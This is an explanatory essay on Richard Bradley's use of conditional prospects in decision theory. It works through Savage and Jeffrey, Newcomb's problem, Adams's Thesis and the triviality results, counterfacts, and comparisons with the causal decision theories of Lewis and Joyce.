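# Richard Bradley's use of conditionals in causal decision theory

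## The problem of valuing an action: Savage, Jeffrey and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what their actions will lead to. The standard view is that an agent ought to choose the option with the greatest expected value, which is the average of the values she assigns to its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Most decision theorists accept this, but they disagree about what an option is and which probabilities should be the weights.

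Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) is an attempt to rework decision theory for people with limited information and limited powers of reasoning. Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wants principles for how such people should decide, not a description of how they do. He calls this "a normative theory of rationality for the bounded" in his August 2015 draft of the book. Limited agents are treated fully only in the last of the book's four parts. The chapters that matter for causal decision theory come earlier and concern an ideal reasoner who has opinions about more things than the usual theory allows for. For example, she has a view on whether it will rain and also on whether the match would go ahead if it did. Chapter 6 covers conditional attitudes, meaning what a person believes and wants on the supposition that something is so. Chapter 7 covers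 conditionals themselves, possibilities of the form "if this, then that", as things a person can believe or desire. Chapter 8 is about what makes a conditional true, and chapter 9 applies these ideas to choosing an action. Seamus Bradley explains in his review of the book that the older theories of choice, including causal decision theory, appear in chapter 9 as special cases of a single general theory.

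### Savage's states, consequences and acts

In Bradley's first example in the draft, someone chooses between walking and taking the bus to an appointment that she does not want to miss. If she walks, she will be a little late. If she takes the bus, she will be early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The numbers measure how good each result would be for her.

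| | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Light traffic (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

The expected value of the bus is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −0.5. Walking is worth −1 whatever the traffic, so she should take the bus. If her credence, or degree of belief, in heavy traffic is p, the bus is worth 1 − 3p, so walking is better when p is above two thirds.

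This way of laying out a decision comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage distinguishes states, consequences and acts. States are features of the world outside the agent's control that determine what follows from her choice, like the traffic. Consequences are whatever she cares about, like arriving late with a ticket to pay for. An act is just a function from states to consequences, so taking the bus is the function that pairs heavy traffic with "late, with a ticket" and light traffic with "early, with a ticket". Bradley later rewrites such acts as strings of conditionals. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, she ranks them as though by expected value, and her credences and values can both be recovered from the ranking.

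The theory applies only to problems that the agent has framed in the right way, and Bradley finds three conditions on the framing.

1. The state must settle what consequence each act has. "Rain" is usually too coarse a state for this. In an earlier introduction to the subject, Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014), he points out that an umbrella may have holes in it, or the wind may blow it inside out, so that taking one in the rain has no definite result.
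2. The states must be causally and probabilistically independent of the act. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reasons that if he is going to pass his exam then studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail it is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as states when studying affects which of them comes about.
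3. The value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs, or on the act that produces it. Bradley might prefer £100 to a case of wine in ordinary times and the wine to the £100 when inflation is high. "Receiving £100" then has no fixed value to enter in the table.

An agent can usually satisfy any one of these by redescribing her problem. Bradley argues that it is difficult to satisfy them all at once, because a redescription that helps satisfy one can violate another. She can be certain what an umbrella will do for her in the rain if she describes the consequence vaguely enough, for example as "having some means of protection". But the value of having protection depends on how cold the rain is and how hard the wind blows, so she must include these details in the description to give the consequence a fixed value.

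Savage's own remedy was to specify consequences in every respect that matters to the agent. This creates another problem, because his theorem requires every function from states to consequences to count as an act. If "£100 while inflation is low" is a consequence, then some act yields it in states where inflation is high. Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, who replied that such acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry" and need not be available to anyone. Bradley thinks that Savage underrated the problem. This seems right, because the theorem derives the agent's credences from her preferences among acts, and nobody has a considered preference about an act that makes no sense.

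### Jeffrey's two changes

Richard Jeffrey, one of the supervisors of Bradley's doctoral thesis, proposed a theory without these restrictions. He made two changes to Savage's theory.

Jeffrey began by dropping the division between the things people believe and the things they want, and treated both as propositions. The proposition that it will rain is a state to a farmer and a consequence to a shaman who knows a rain dance, and nothing in the proposition itself makes it one or the other. Because states and consequences are the same kind of thing, the theory can let the value of £100 vary with the rate of inflation. Bradley calls the objects of belief and desire "prospects", and his main innovation is to add conditional prospects to the ones Jeffrey used.

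Jeffrey also changed the idea of an action, which he took to be a proposition that the agent can make true at will. He did not want to count arbitrary functions from states to consequences as actions, because many of them conflict with what the agent believes about causes. A traveller may think she can make it true that she will be on time if the traffic is light and late if it is heavy, but she will hardly think she can make it true that she will be late if it is light and on time if it is heavy. An agent also does not have to know what her action would lead to in every state. To evaluate taking an umbrella, she only needs to judge how probable it is that she will stay dry if she takes it.

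The measure of value that goes with this picture is desirability, written V: how good it would be to learn that a prospect is true. Credence is written P. For two prospects X and Y that cannot both be true, Jeffrey requires that

V(X or Y) = [P(X) · V(X) + P(Y) · V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

A prospect that could come true in several ways is therefore worth the average of what those ways are worth, weighted by how probable each is given that the prospect is true. In Bradley's example, the desirability of a trip to the beach is the average of the desirabilities of the beach in sun and the beach in rain, each weighted by the probability of that weather given that the trip is taken. Actions are prospects too, so they also have desirabilities, and Jeffrey's rule of choice needs nothing more. Bradley's *Taking Action* (2017, chapter 9) summarizes the rule as saying that the agent should "pick one with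 greatest desirability" from the prospects that are options for her.

Bradley builds on Jeffrey's theory largely because it places few demands on how an agent frames her problem. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) grant that Savage's definitions fit ordinary usage badly, but argue that a solution would have to keep states, consequences and acts distinct, and that blurring them does not help to formalise them. This objection has force against Jeffrey's original theory, in which propositions have no internal structure to mark them as states, consequences or acts. It has less force against Bradley's, which uses conditionals to restore some of that structure, as Mongin and Baccelli acknowledge.

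### One formula, two readings

The draft contains a formula general enough to cover both Savage and Jeffrey. For an action α and states S₁ to Sₙ,

V(α) = Σ P_α(S_i) · U(α, S_i).

Here U(α, S_i) is the utility of what α leads to in state S_i, and P_α(S_i) is the probability of that state "induced by" α. The subscript allows the probabilities to differ between actions. If they do not differ, and if the utility of each consequence is the same in every state, the formula reduces to Savage's. The bus example is such a case. One passenger more or less does not affect the traffic, so P_α(heavy) is 0.5 for both the bus and walking, and the formula again gives −0.5.

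The difficulty is how to define "induced". Jeffrey took P_α(S) to be P(S | α), the agent's credence in S conditional on her performing α, which is P(S and α) divided by P(α). On this definition, the sum is the action's desirability in Jeffrey's sense. But a conditional credence reflects what one thing indicates about another, whether or not either influences the other. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss does not affect the second.

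The 2014 introduction gives an everyday example of why this matters. Bradley is deciding whether to eat next week at Chez Posh, a very expensive restaurant. People who eat there tend to be rich, so the probability that he is rich given that he eats there is high. Being rich and having a good meal is highly desirable, so by Jeffrey's rule eating at Chez Posh is also highly desirable, and he should go. This is terrible advice if he cannot afford it, because eating there would make him poorer, even though it would be evidence that he is rich.

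An action's choice-worthiness is the quantity an agent should maximise when she chooses. According to evidential decision theory, it is the action's desirability, computed with probabilities conditional on her performing the action. According to causal decision theory, it depends on what the action would bring about, not on what the action is evidence for. A causal decision theorist can keep the draft's formula if P_α is something other than P(· | α), but the sum then measures choice-worthiness and is no longer desirability in Jeffrey's sense. According to Bradley's summary of chapter 9, most philosophers who work on decision theory now accept the causal objections to Jeffrey.

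Bradley chose the restaurant example because he thought the more famous one raised side issues, but the restaurant example has its own weakness. A man who has just seen that his bank balance is low learns nothing more about it from deciding to book a table. His credence that he is rich will be low whether or not he conditions on the dinner, so he will stay at home if he follows Jeffrey's rule. To separate the two theories cleanly, we need a case in which the agent cannot find out the relevant fact before she acts.

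### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published such a case in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take both. She knows all of this. Suppose also that he is right 99 per cent of the time whichever choice she makes, and that she values each extra dollar equally.

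| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With Jeffrey's conditional credences in the formula, the desirabilities are:

V(one box) = (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

V(both) = (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

By Jeffrey's rule she should take one box, since its desirability is much higher than that of taking both. With these payoffs, taking one box is more desirable whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, which is barely better than chance.

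The argument for taking both boxes uses no probabilities. The predictor has already made his prediction, and nothing she does now can change whether the million is in the opaque box. If it is there, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is not, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way she is $1,000 better off taking both, so decision theorists say that taking both dominates taking one.

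The student who decided not to study used the same pattern of argument, and he was wrong. Defenders of two boxes can explain that studying influences whether the student passes, whereas choosing a box has no influence on a forecast that already exists. Defenders of one box reply that people who take one box end up with more money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that the problem is unusual because it rewards irrationality, and some add that it may be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, even though doing so is still irrational at the moment of choice. Neither argument is likely to convince an opponent, because both sides already agree that one-boxers end up richer and disagree about whether this counts in favour of their choice.

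Savage's framework cannot settle Newcomb's problem, because it requires states that are both causally and probabilistically independent of the act. The predictor's forecast is causally independent of what the agent does, but her credence about the forecast shifts with her choice. Bradley wrote in 2014 that the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of dominance reasoning, applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts she is comparing. The argument for taking both boxes fails this condition if independence is judged by conditional credences, but meets it if independence is judged by how probable each forecast would be if she chose one way or the other.

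In a reply to his critics, *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022), Bradley credits the philosopher James Joyce with having since persuaded him that causal decision theory is correct. He therefore cannot use P(· | α) as P_α in the formula when an action is evidence for something it does not cause. This leaves open which probabilities he should use instead.

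## Describing an option with conditionals

Bradley has to explain what the probabilities are for before he can choose them, and their purpose depends on how the agent describes her options. He describes the options with conditional prospects, writing X → Y for "if X, then Y".

Wanting a conditional to be true is different from wanting something on a condition. Richard Bradley's book illustrates this with an example about a bully, which Seamus Bradley quotes in his review. Richard Bradley would prefer to be someone who would act bravely, and not run away, if a bully confronted him. This is a preference he has now, between two conditionals. He also predicts that if a bully did confront him, he would prefer to run. That preference is conditional, because he has it only on the supposition that the bully is there.

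In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006, published in a journal in 2007), Bradley compares preferences between conditionals to estimates of height in a landscape. A walker can estimate from where she stands how high a hill will look from somewhere else, but this is not the same as going there and looking. Similarly, an agent forms all her preferences between conditionals from her present point of view.

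### Acts as conjunctions

Bradley rewrites Savage's functions as conjunctions. For the traveller in the bus example, taking the bus becomes "if the traffic is heavy, I arrive late with a ticket to pay for, and if it is light, I arrive early with one". In symbols, an act is

(S₁ → C₁)(S₂ → C₂) … (Sₙ → Cₙ),

where prospects written side by side are all true together. Nobody believes or desires a function, but a conjunction of conditionals is a prospect like any other, so Jeffrey's measure of desirability can apply to it. In his 2022 reply, Bradley specifies that these conditionals are indicative ("if the traffic is heavy, I will be late") and not counterfactual ("if the traffic had been heavy, I would have been late").

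This also removes some of the senseless acts that Savage had to allow, such as the one that yields "£100 while inflation is low" when inflation is high. In the logic of the 2007 paper, a conditional is a contradiction if its first part is possible but incompatible with its second. Contradictions have no desirability, so the agent never has to rank this act.

### From the axioms to Savage's formula

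The paper assumes that credences in plain facts obey the usual laws of probability and that desirabilities of plain facts obey Jeffrey's averaging rule. It sets the desirability of a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", at zero because a tautology is never news. Three further axioms cover conditionals.

1. Adams's Thesis: P(X → Y) = P(Y | X). Credence in "if X, then Y" equals the conditional probability of Y given X.
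2. The desirability of a conditional: V(X → Y) = V(Y given X) · P(X), where V(Y given X) = V(XY) − V(X). This difference is how much better or worse Y would make things if X were true.
3. Additivity: if exactly one of S₁ to Sₙ must be true, the desirability of (S₁ → C₁) … (Sₙ → Cₙ) is the sum of the desirabilities of the separate conditionals.

The product in the second axiom can be explained by considering two cases. Either X is true and Y comes with it, which has probability P(X) and value V(XY), or X is false, which has probability P(not-X) and value V(not-X). The conditional is then worth P(X) · V(XY) + P(not-X) · V(not-X). Because the tautology is worth zero, P(not-X) · V(not-X) equals −P(X) · V(X). Substituting this gives P(X) · [V(XY) − V(X)], which is the axiom.

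Savage's formula now follows in a few lines. By additivity, the act is worth

Σ V(S_i → C_i).

By the second axiom, this equals

Σ P(S_i) · [V(S_i C_i) − V(S_i)] = Σ P(S_i) · V(S_i C_i) − Σ P(S_i) · V(S_i).

The states between them exhaust the possibilities, so by Jeffrey's averaging rule the last sum is the desirability of a tautology, which is zero. What remains is

Σ P(S_i) · V(S_i C_i).

To check this on the bus example, keep the draft's numbers and suppose that heavy traffic is in itself worth −0.5 to the traveller and light traffic 0.5. (The two must average to zero. These values leave room for outcomes outside the table, such as a postponed appointment.)

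| | Value of the "if heavy" conditional | Value of the "if light" conditional | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 0.5 × (−2 + 0.5) = −0.75 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Walk | 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.25 | 0.5 × (−1 − 0.5) = −0.75 | −1 |

The sums match the expected values Bradley computes in the draft. The formula is more general than Savage's because it assigns a value to each consequence together with its state.

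The weights in the formula are the unconditional probabilities of the states. Each weight comes from the P(X) in the second axiom, where X is the first part of a conditional, and the conjunction does not mention the agent performing any action. Jeffrey's rule for an action, by contrast, weights each state by its probability given that she performs the action. In 2007, Bradley held that the two formulas do not compete, because Jeffrey's applies to a prospect that could come true in several ways and Savage's applies to a conjunction of conditionals. This division is harder to defend when an action is evidence about the state, as in Newcomb's problem.

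### How much the derivation assumes

Additivity is the most contestable of the three axioms. In 2007 Bradley based it on a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which he thought needed no further comment. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, discuss a case that counts against it. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a fair coin than give the kidney to either patient without one. The coin toss is the conjunction "if heads, Ann gets it, and if tails, Bob gets it". If heads and tails do not matter in themselves, Savage's formula makes the toss worth the average of Ann's getting the kidney and Bob's getting it, so the toss cannot be worth more than both.

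Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference by saying that Ann's getting the kidney is better if Bob would have got it had the coin landed the other way. Savage's formula rules this out, because it requires that only what actually happens matters and that what would happen in one state doesn't affect the value of what would happen in another. They think rationality requires neither, and conclude that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Savage's formula then holds only for agents with a particular kind of preference. This seems right, since preferring fair procedures is hardly a mistake in reasoning.

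Mongin and Baccelli raise a different doubt. The derivation starts from credences and desirabilities, whereas Savage obtained his from preferences. Ethan Bolker proved a theorem that does this for Jeffrey's theory, but it allows more than one pair of P and V to fit the same preferences. This doesn't affect Jeffrey's own rule, because all such pairs rank plain facts in the same order. But they may rank options differently by Σ P(S_i) · V(S_i C_i).

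In the bus example, this can change whether the traveller should take the bus. We can multiply her credence in each plain fact X by 1 + 0.4 · V(X) and divide its desirability by the same factor. As long as everything is worth more than −2.5, the new numbers still obey Jeffrey's averaging rule and rank every plain fact as before. But her credence in heavy traffic falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Being late with a ticket in heavy traffic goes from −2 to −10, being early with a ticket in light traffic goes from 1 to about 0.71, and being a little late goes from −1 to about −1.67. By Savage's formula the bus is now worth about −3.57 and walking about −1.67, so she should walk. Her preferences among plain facts don't determine which set of numbers is hers.

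In the book, Bradley mainly relies on a theorem of James Joyce's that removes the ambiguity by taking as given both the agent's preferences and her comparisons of probability. Mongin and Baccelli object that this abandons the main tradition in decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. Bradley concedes this, but points out that his 2007 theorem uses only preferences. Unlike in Bolker's theorem, the agent also has preferences between conditionals. If she prefers the conjunction describing the bus to the one describing walking, the second set of numbers cannot be hers. Bradley proves that her credences are then unique, and that her desirabilities are unique except for the choice of unit.

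This answers the objection, but the theorem needs strong assumptions. One is that any prospect can be made exactly as desirable as any other by adding some further circumstance to it. Another is that for any two prospects there is a third worth as much as both together, so there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. Bradley regards both as technical conveniences and says a more complicated proof could do without the unlimited range. Even so, the agent must have a complete ranking of an enormous number of conditionals, which is a lot to ask of the limited agents Bradley has in mind.

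### Adams's Thesis and the triviality results

The derivation of Savage's formula doesn't use Adams's Thesis, but Bradley had proved earlier that the second axiom implies the thesis, provided that conditionals with the same first part obey the ordinary rules for probability and desirability. So if the thesis is false, either the second axiom is false or those conditionals don't obey the ordinary rules.

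Adams's Thesis is plausible on its face. Someone who has no intention of climbing Mount Everest would not call it probable that if he tries, he will succeed. The thesis gives the same result, because success is improbable given an attempt. On the rival view that "if X, then Y" just means "either X is false or Y is true", the claim is very probable because he will not try.

In 1976, however, David Lewis proved that the thesis conflicts with standard assumptions about meaning and belief. Philosophers call his proof and its successors triviality results, because they show that the thesis could hold only in languages too limited to be of interest. Bradley gives a simple argument of this kind in *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals* (2012). On the standard view, a prospect is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a person may spread her credence over worlds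 in any way that obeys the laws of probability.

Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the first, someone tosses a coin and it lands heads. In the second, someone tosses it and it lands tails. In the third, nobody tosses it. The prospect "if tossed, heads" is true in the first world and false in the second, but it isn't obvious how to evaluate it in the third.

- Suppose it is true there. A person might divide her credence equally between the second and third worlds. The probability of heads given a toss is then zero, so by Adams's Thesis her credence in the conditional should be zero. But the conditional is true in a world to which she gives credence 0.5.
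- Suppose it is false there. Then it is true in exactly the same worlds as "someone tosses the coin and it lands heads". If her credences in the three worlds are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the thesis requires a credence of 0.5 in the conditional, but the worlds where it is true add up to only 0.25.

Bradley's first answer, in 2007, was to deny that conditionals always obey Boolean logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Plain facts still obey it, as do conditionals with the same "if" part, but the whole collection of prospects need not. P covers plain facts and simple conditionals, but not mixtures of the two such as "nobody tosses the coin, and if tossed, heads". This blocks the argument above, which relies on adding up the credence a conditional receives from the different facts. The drawback is that the rules do not specify what would make a conditional true. Bradley also had reason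 for caution, because his earlier paper *More triviality* (1999) had cast "severe doubt" on whether any non-Boolean semantics could accommodate the thesis.

### Sequences of worlds

His second answer, in the 2012 paper, keeps classical logic and changes what a prospect is. A world specifies what is the case. To know whether a conditional is true, we also need to know what is or would be the case if its first part were true. Bradley calls these additional facts counterfacts. With a single supposition, a prospect is a set of ordered pairs of worlds, where the first world in each pair is the actual world and the second is the world that is or would be actual on the supposition.

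This example uses the coin again, with the supposition that someone tosses it. The coin is fair, and the probability of a toss is 0.4. The entries are credences in the pairs.

| Actual world | Supposed world: heads | Supposed world: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed, heads | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tossed, tails | 0 | 0.2 |
| Not tossed | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In this table, each row is a plain fact and each column is a conditional. The conditional "if tossed, heads" is the first column, and its credence is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The probability of heads given a toss is 0.2 / 0.4, which is also 0.5, as Adams's Thesis requires.

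This agreement follows from two principles. Centring requires that if someone does toss the coin, the supposed world is the actual one, which explains the zeros. Restricted Independence requires that credence in each supposed world be the same whether or not the supposition is true. Centring makes the probability of the first column given a toss equal to the probability of heads given a toss. Restricted Independence makes the column's probability the same given no toss, so this is also its overall probability.

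The person in the earlier problem case was certain the coin had not landed heads, and gave credence 0.5 each to "tossed, tails" and "not tossed". All her credence in a toss now lies in the tails column. Restricted Independence puts all her credence in "not tossed" there too, so her credence in "if tossed, heads" is zero, as it should be. This was impossible before, because there was only one untossed world and the conditional had to be either true or false in it.

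Restricted Independence is reasonable for indicative conditionals but not for counterfactuals, so it is not a principle about supposition in general. An agent who knows only that a coin did not land heads should conclude that if someone tossed it, it landed tails. But she has no reason to conclude that if someone had tossed it, it would have landed tails.

Each further supposition adds one world, so the pairs become longer sequences. A Savage act with two states requires sequences of three worlds: the actual world, the world under the supposition of S₁ and the world under the supposition of S₂. The act is the set of sequences in which C₁ is true in the second world and C₂ is true in the third.

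### Are there enough counterfacts?

A drawback of this answer is that the actual world no longer determines which conditionals are true. Sometimes the facts do seem to determine this, as when the chemistry of sugar and the temperature of the coffee determine whether the sugar would have dissolved. But no amount of evidence seems to establish whether the Allies would have lost the war if Hitler had captured Moscow. In Bradley's semantics, there is still a counterfact one way or the other.

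The philosopher Alan Hájek denies this. He accepts that there are some counterfacts, but not one for every conditional. One example is the conditional that if Sophie had gone to the parade, she would have seen Pedro dance. She might have stood in the wrong place, or looked away at the crucial moment. Hájek concludes that this conditional is false and, by the same reasoning, that the conditional that she would not have seen him is also false.

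Hájek's deeper reason comes from chance. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, he imagines a coin that nobody ever tosses. If tossing it is a genuinely chancy process, he argues, there is no fact about how it would have landed, and to insist that there is one is to deny that the process is chancy. The problem remains even when one outcome is very likely. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.999999, and someone infers that the coin would land heads. By the same reasoning, it would land heads on each of 100 million tosses, and so on all of them. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the same reasoning also implies that it would not land heads on all of them.

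Bradley replies that our not being able to find out what the counterfacts are does not show that there are none, since we often cannot find out what is happening very far away either. If Sophie had gone, she would either have seen Pedro or not, and we do not know which. He adds that his theory builds counterfacts out of possible worlds, so it has no metaphysical commitments beyond those of ordinary possible-worlds semantics and does not require counterfacts to be real or basic features of the world. Orri Stefánsson, in *Humean supervenience and multidimensional semantics* (2014), argued that the semantics is even compatible with the view that non-modal facts ultimately determine all conditionals. Bradley also asks what theory without counterfacts explains as much about how people use conditionals.

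The point about ignorance is correct, but it does not answer the argument from chance, which is about what there is to know. The claim about Sophie assumes what is in dispute. On Lewis's theory, a counterfactual is true only if its second part holds in all the nearest worlds where its first part is true. If Sophie sees Pedro in some of those worlds and misses him in others, "she would have seen him or not seen him" is true, but neither "she would have seen him" nor "she would not have seen him" is. Bradley's logic rules this out, because it includes the principle that "if X, then Y or Z" implies "if X, then Y, or if X, then Z". He had noted in the 2007 paper that Lewis's theory violates this principle.

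Bradley has a better answer to the 100 million tosses. He can give each conditional "this toss would land heads" a credence of 0.999999 without asserting that any of them is true, and be almost certain that at least one toss would land tails. Those credences are consistent, and they are what a decision-maker needs. But if Hájek is right, the decision-maker should have almost no credence in either conditional about Sophie, and would have to weigh outcomes by their chances instead. Savage's formula would still work, because its weights are credences in plain facts about the state. Bradley's case for counterfacts matters more when the agent asks what would happen if she acted.

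## Supposing that the action is performed: Bradley, Lewis and Joyce

To value an action, an agent supposes that she performs it and asks what follows. There are two ways of supposing something, and they can give opposite answers. In *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, Bradley (2021) gives the example of Jim, an investor who hardly ever loses money. Ostrich futures have become fashionable, but an onlooker thinks the market is a bubble and doubts that Jim will invest. She can accept both that if Jim does invest, he will make a lot of money, and that if he were to invest, he would lose money.

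If she supposes evidentially that Jim invests, she concludes that he will make money. She adds "Jim invests" to her beliefs as though she had just learned it, and because she still believes that Jim knows the market, she infers that it is not a bubble after all. If she supposes interventionally that he invests, she concludes that he would lose money. She treats the investment as the result of an outside intervention, as if somebody had placed the order in Jim's name without asking him. She keeps her view of the market and of what investing in it leads to, but gives up the belief that Jim's investment reflects what he knows.

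Suppose her credence that the market is sound is 0.1. She thinks Jim will invest with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.02 if it is a bubble, and that anyone who invests makes a profit in a sound market and a loss in a bubble. Under the evidential supposition that Jim invests, her credence in a profit is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or about 0.82. Under the interventional supposition it is 0.1, which is her credence that the market is sound.

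Once she learns how ostrich futures have performed, the two suppositions give the same result, because Jim's investing is no longer evidence about anything she doesn't know. For the same reason, the restaurant example did not distinguish the two theories.

Evidential supposition also never requires us to give up a fact we are certain of. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, illustrate this with Richard Nixon and the nuclear button. If we suppose that he did press it, we must conclude that some safeguard worked, since we know there was no nuclear war. But if we suppose that he had pressed it, we can also suppose that war followed.

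Joyce (1999), in *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, traces the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory to the kind of supposition each uses. Both sides evaluate an action on the supposition that the agent performs it, but evidential theorists use evidential supposition and causal theorists use interventional supposition. Joyce thinks the two sides can share a single theory of value.

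### Uncertainty about what would happen

A person can know everything about the actual world and still not know what would have happened if they had acted differently. In his 2022 reply, Bradley imagines wanting both to be first in line for a new show and to finish dinner. Suppose he leaves at once, is first in line, and later learns every actual fact about the evening. He may still wonder whether he would have been late if he had stayed to eat.

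Bradley's pairs of worlds can represent this. The agent gives all his credence to pairs with the same actual world, but he might give 0.7 to those in which he would have been late and 0.3 to the others. He is then uncertain only about a counterfact. Bradley thinks it would be hard to explain why anyone should want the right answer to such a question if there were no truth of the matter.

Pairs of worlds can also represent both suppositions about Jim. In this table, the rows show what is actually the case and the columns show what would happen if he were to invest.

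| Actual world | Would make a profit | Would make a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, market sound | 0.08 | 0 |
| Invests, market a bubble | 0 | 0.018 |
| Does not invest, market sound | 0.02 | 0 |
| Does not invest, market a bubble | 0 | 0.882 |

The profit column adds up to 0.1, which is the interventional answer. To get the evidential answer, the onlooker uses only the rows in which Jim invests and divides 0.08 by 0.098, which gives about 0.82. The two answers differ because her credences violate Restricted Independence. Her credence in the profit column is 0.82 given that Jim invests, but only about 0.02 given that he doesn't.

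Here the state of the market settles what would happen. When nothing the onlooker knows settles it, she needs another guide. Brian Skyrms and others have proposed that credence in a subjunctive conditional ("if Jim were to invest, he would make a profit") should equal the expected chance of a profit given the investment, using the chance at the time Jim made his decision. Bradley objects that this leaves people too unsure once they learn how things turned out. Suppose the onlooker thinks the chance was 0, 0.5 or 1, with credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and then learns that ostrich futures did well. She should now be certain that Jim would have made a profit. But she can rule out only a chance of 0, so her credences in the other two become 0.6 and 0.4, and the proposal gives the conditional a credence of only 0.7.

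Bradley proposes replacing the chance with the credence of an ideal expert, who reasons faultlessly and knows as much as anyone could at the time. The onlooker's credence in the conditional should be her expectation of the expert's credence in a profit given the investment. This gives 0.1 in the original case, since the expert already knows whether the market is a bubble and learns nothing about it from Jim. After the futures have done well, the expert knows that they have, so the onlooker's credence should be 1.

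### One formula and three causal theories

By 2022, Bradley and Joyce agreed that the value of an action A is

Σ V(w_i) · P*_A(w_i),

where each w_i is a possible final outcome and P*_A(w_i) is the agent's credence in it under the supposition of A. P*_A takes the place of the unspecified P_α in the draft's general formula. With evidential supposition the sum is Jeffrey's desirability, and with interventional supposition it is a causal measure of choice-worthiness. If a profit is worth 100 and a loss −50, Jim's investment is worth about 72 by the onlooker's evidential credences and −35 by her interventional ones.

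David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, published in 1981, uses no suppositional probabilities. The agent instead divides her credence among dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, Lewis's formula is

Σ P(K) · V(AK).

In Jim's case there are two such hypotheses, that investing would bring a profit and that it would bring a loss. The onlooker gives them credences of 0.1 and 0.9, so the investment is again worth −35. In the draft, Bradley describes this approach as turning uncertainty about what an action would do into uncertainty about the state of the world.

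Joyce puts the causal information into the probabilities instead. He uses imaging, a procedure that moves the agent's credence in each world to the world, or worlds, that might be actual if she performed the action. The onlooker's credence of 0.882 in "does not invest, market a bubble" moves to a world where Jim invests and makes a loss. That world already had a credence of 0.018, so its total is now 0.9.

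In Bradley's theory, the conditional "if A were performed, w would be the case", written A ↣ w, is a prospect. Bradley holds that a person should believe a conditional to the degree that she believes its second part on the supposition that its first part is true, so P*_A(w) is her credence in A ↣ w.

| | Weights | Where the causal information goes |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | P(K) | Into the states of the world |
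| Joyce | P*_A(w), from imaging | Into the kind of supposition |
| Bradley | P(A ↣ w) | Into credences in conditional prospects |

The three theories also differ over how much is determinate. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates why this matters with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. An agent who takes it loses $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" may both be false. Her credence in each is then zero, so a sum weighted by credences in conditionals gives the bet a value of zero, which makes taking it no worse than declining it.

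Bradley avoids this result because he thinks there is always a counterfact about how the coin would land. If Hájek is right that there is not, Bradley's weights no longer add up to one. Lewis needs only a fact about what the chances would be. Joyce doubts that even this fact always exists. For example, he says the actual facts don't make any number reasonable as the chance that a child you never had would have become a dentist. Bradley's theory therefore has the strongest commitments of the three, although the agent never has to know what the counterfacts are.

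### When the sums agree

To compare Lewis's sum with the suppositional sum, we can group the worlds by the dependency hypothesis that is true in them. The suppositional sum becomes

Σ_K P*_A(K) · [Σ_w P*_A(w | K) · V(w)],

where the inner sum covers the worlds in which K is true. This equals Lewis's sum if two conditions hold.

1. P*_A(K) = P(K). Supposing the action does not change the agent's credence in any dependency hypothesis.
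2. P*_A(w | K) = P(w | AK). Once she has assumed a dependency hypothesis, supposing the action has the same effect as conditioning on it.

Substituting these turns the expression into Σ_K P(K) · [Σ_w P(w | AK) · V(w)]. The part in brackets is V(AK) by Jeffrey's averaging rule, so the expression is Lewis's formula. The conditions are also necessary if the sums are to agree whatever the agent values, because each world must then have the same weight in both sums. This means that P*_A(w) = P(K) · P(w | AK) for each world w in K. Summing this over the worlds in K gives the first condition, and the second then follows.

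The first condition distinguishes causal from evidential supposition. An agent's action does not influence how things depend on her actions, so interventional supposition does not change her credence in any K. Evidential supposition can change these credences. For example, when the onlooker supposes that Jim will in fact invest, her credence that investing would bring a profit rises from 0.1 to 0.82.

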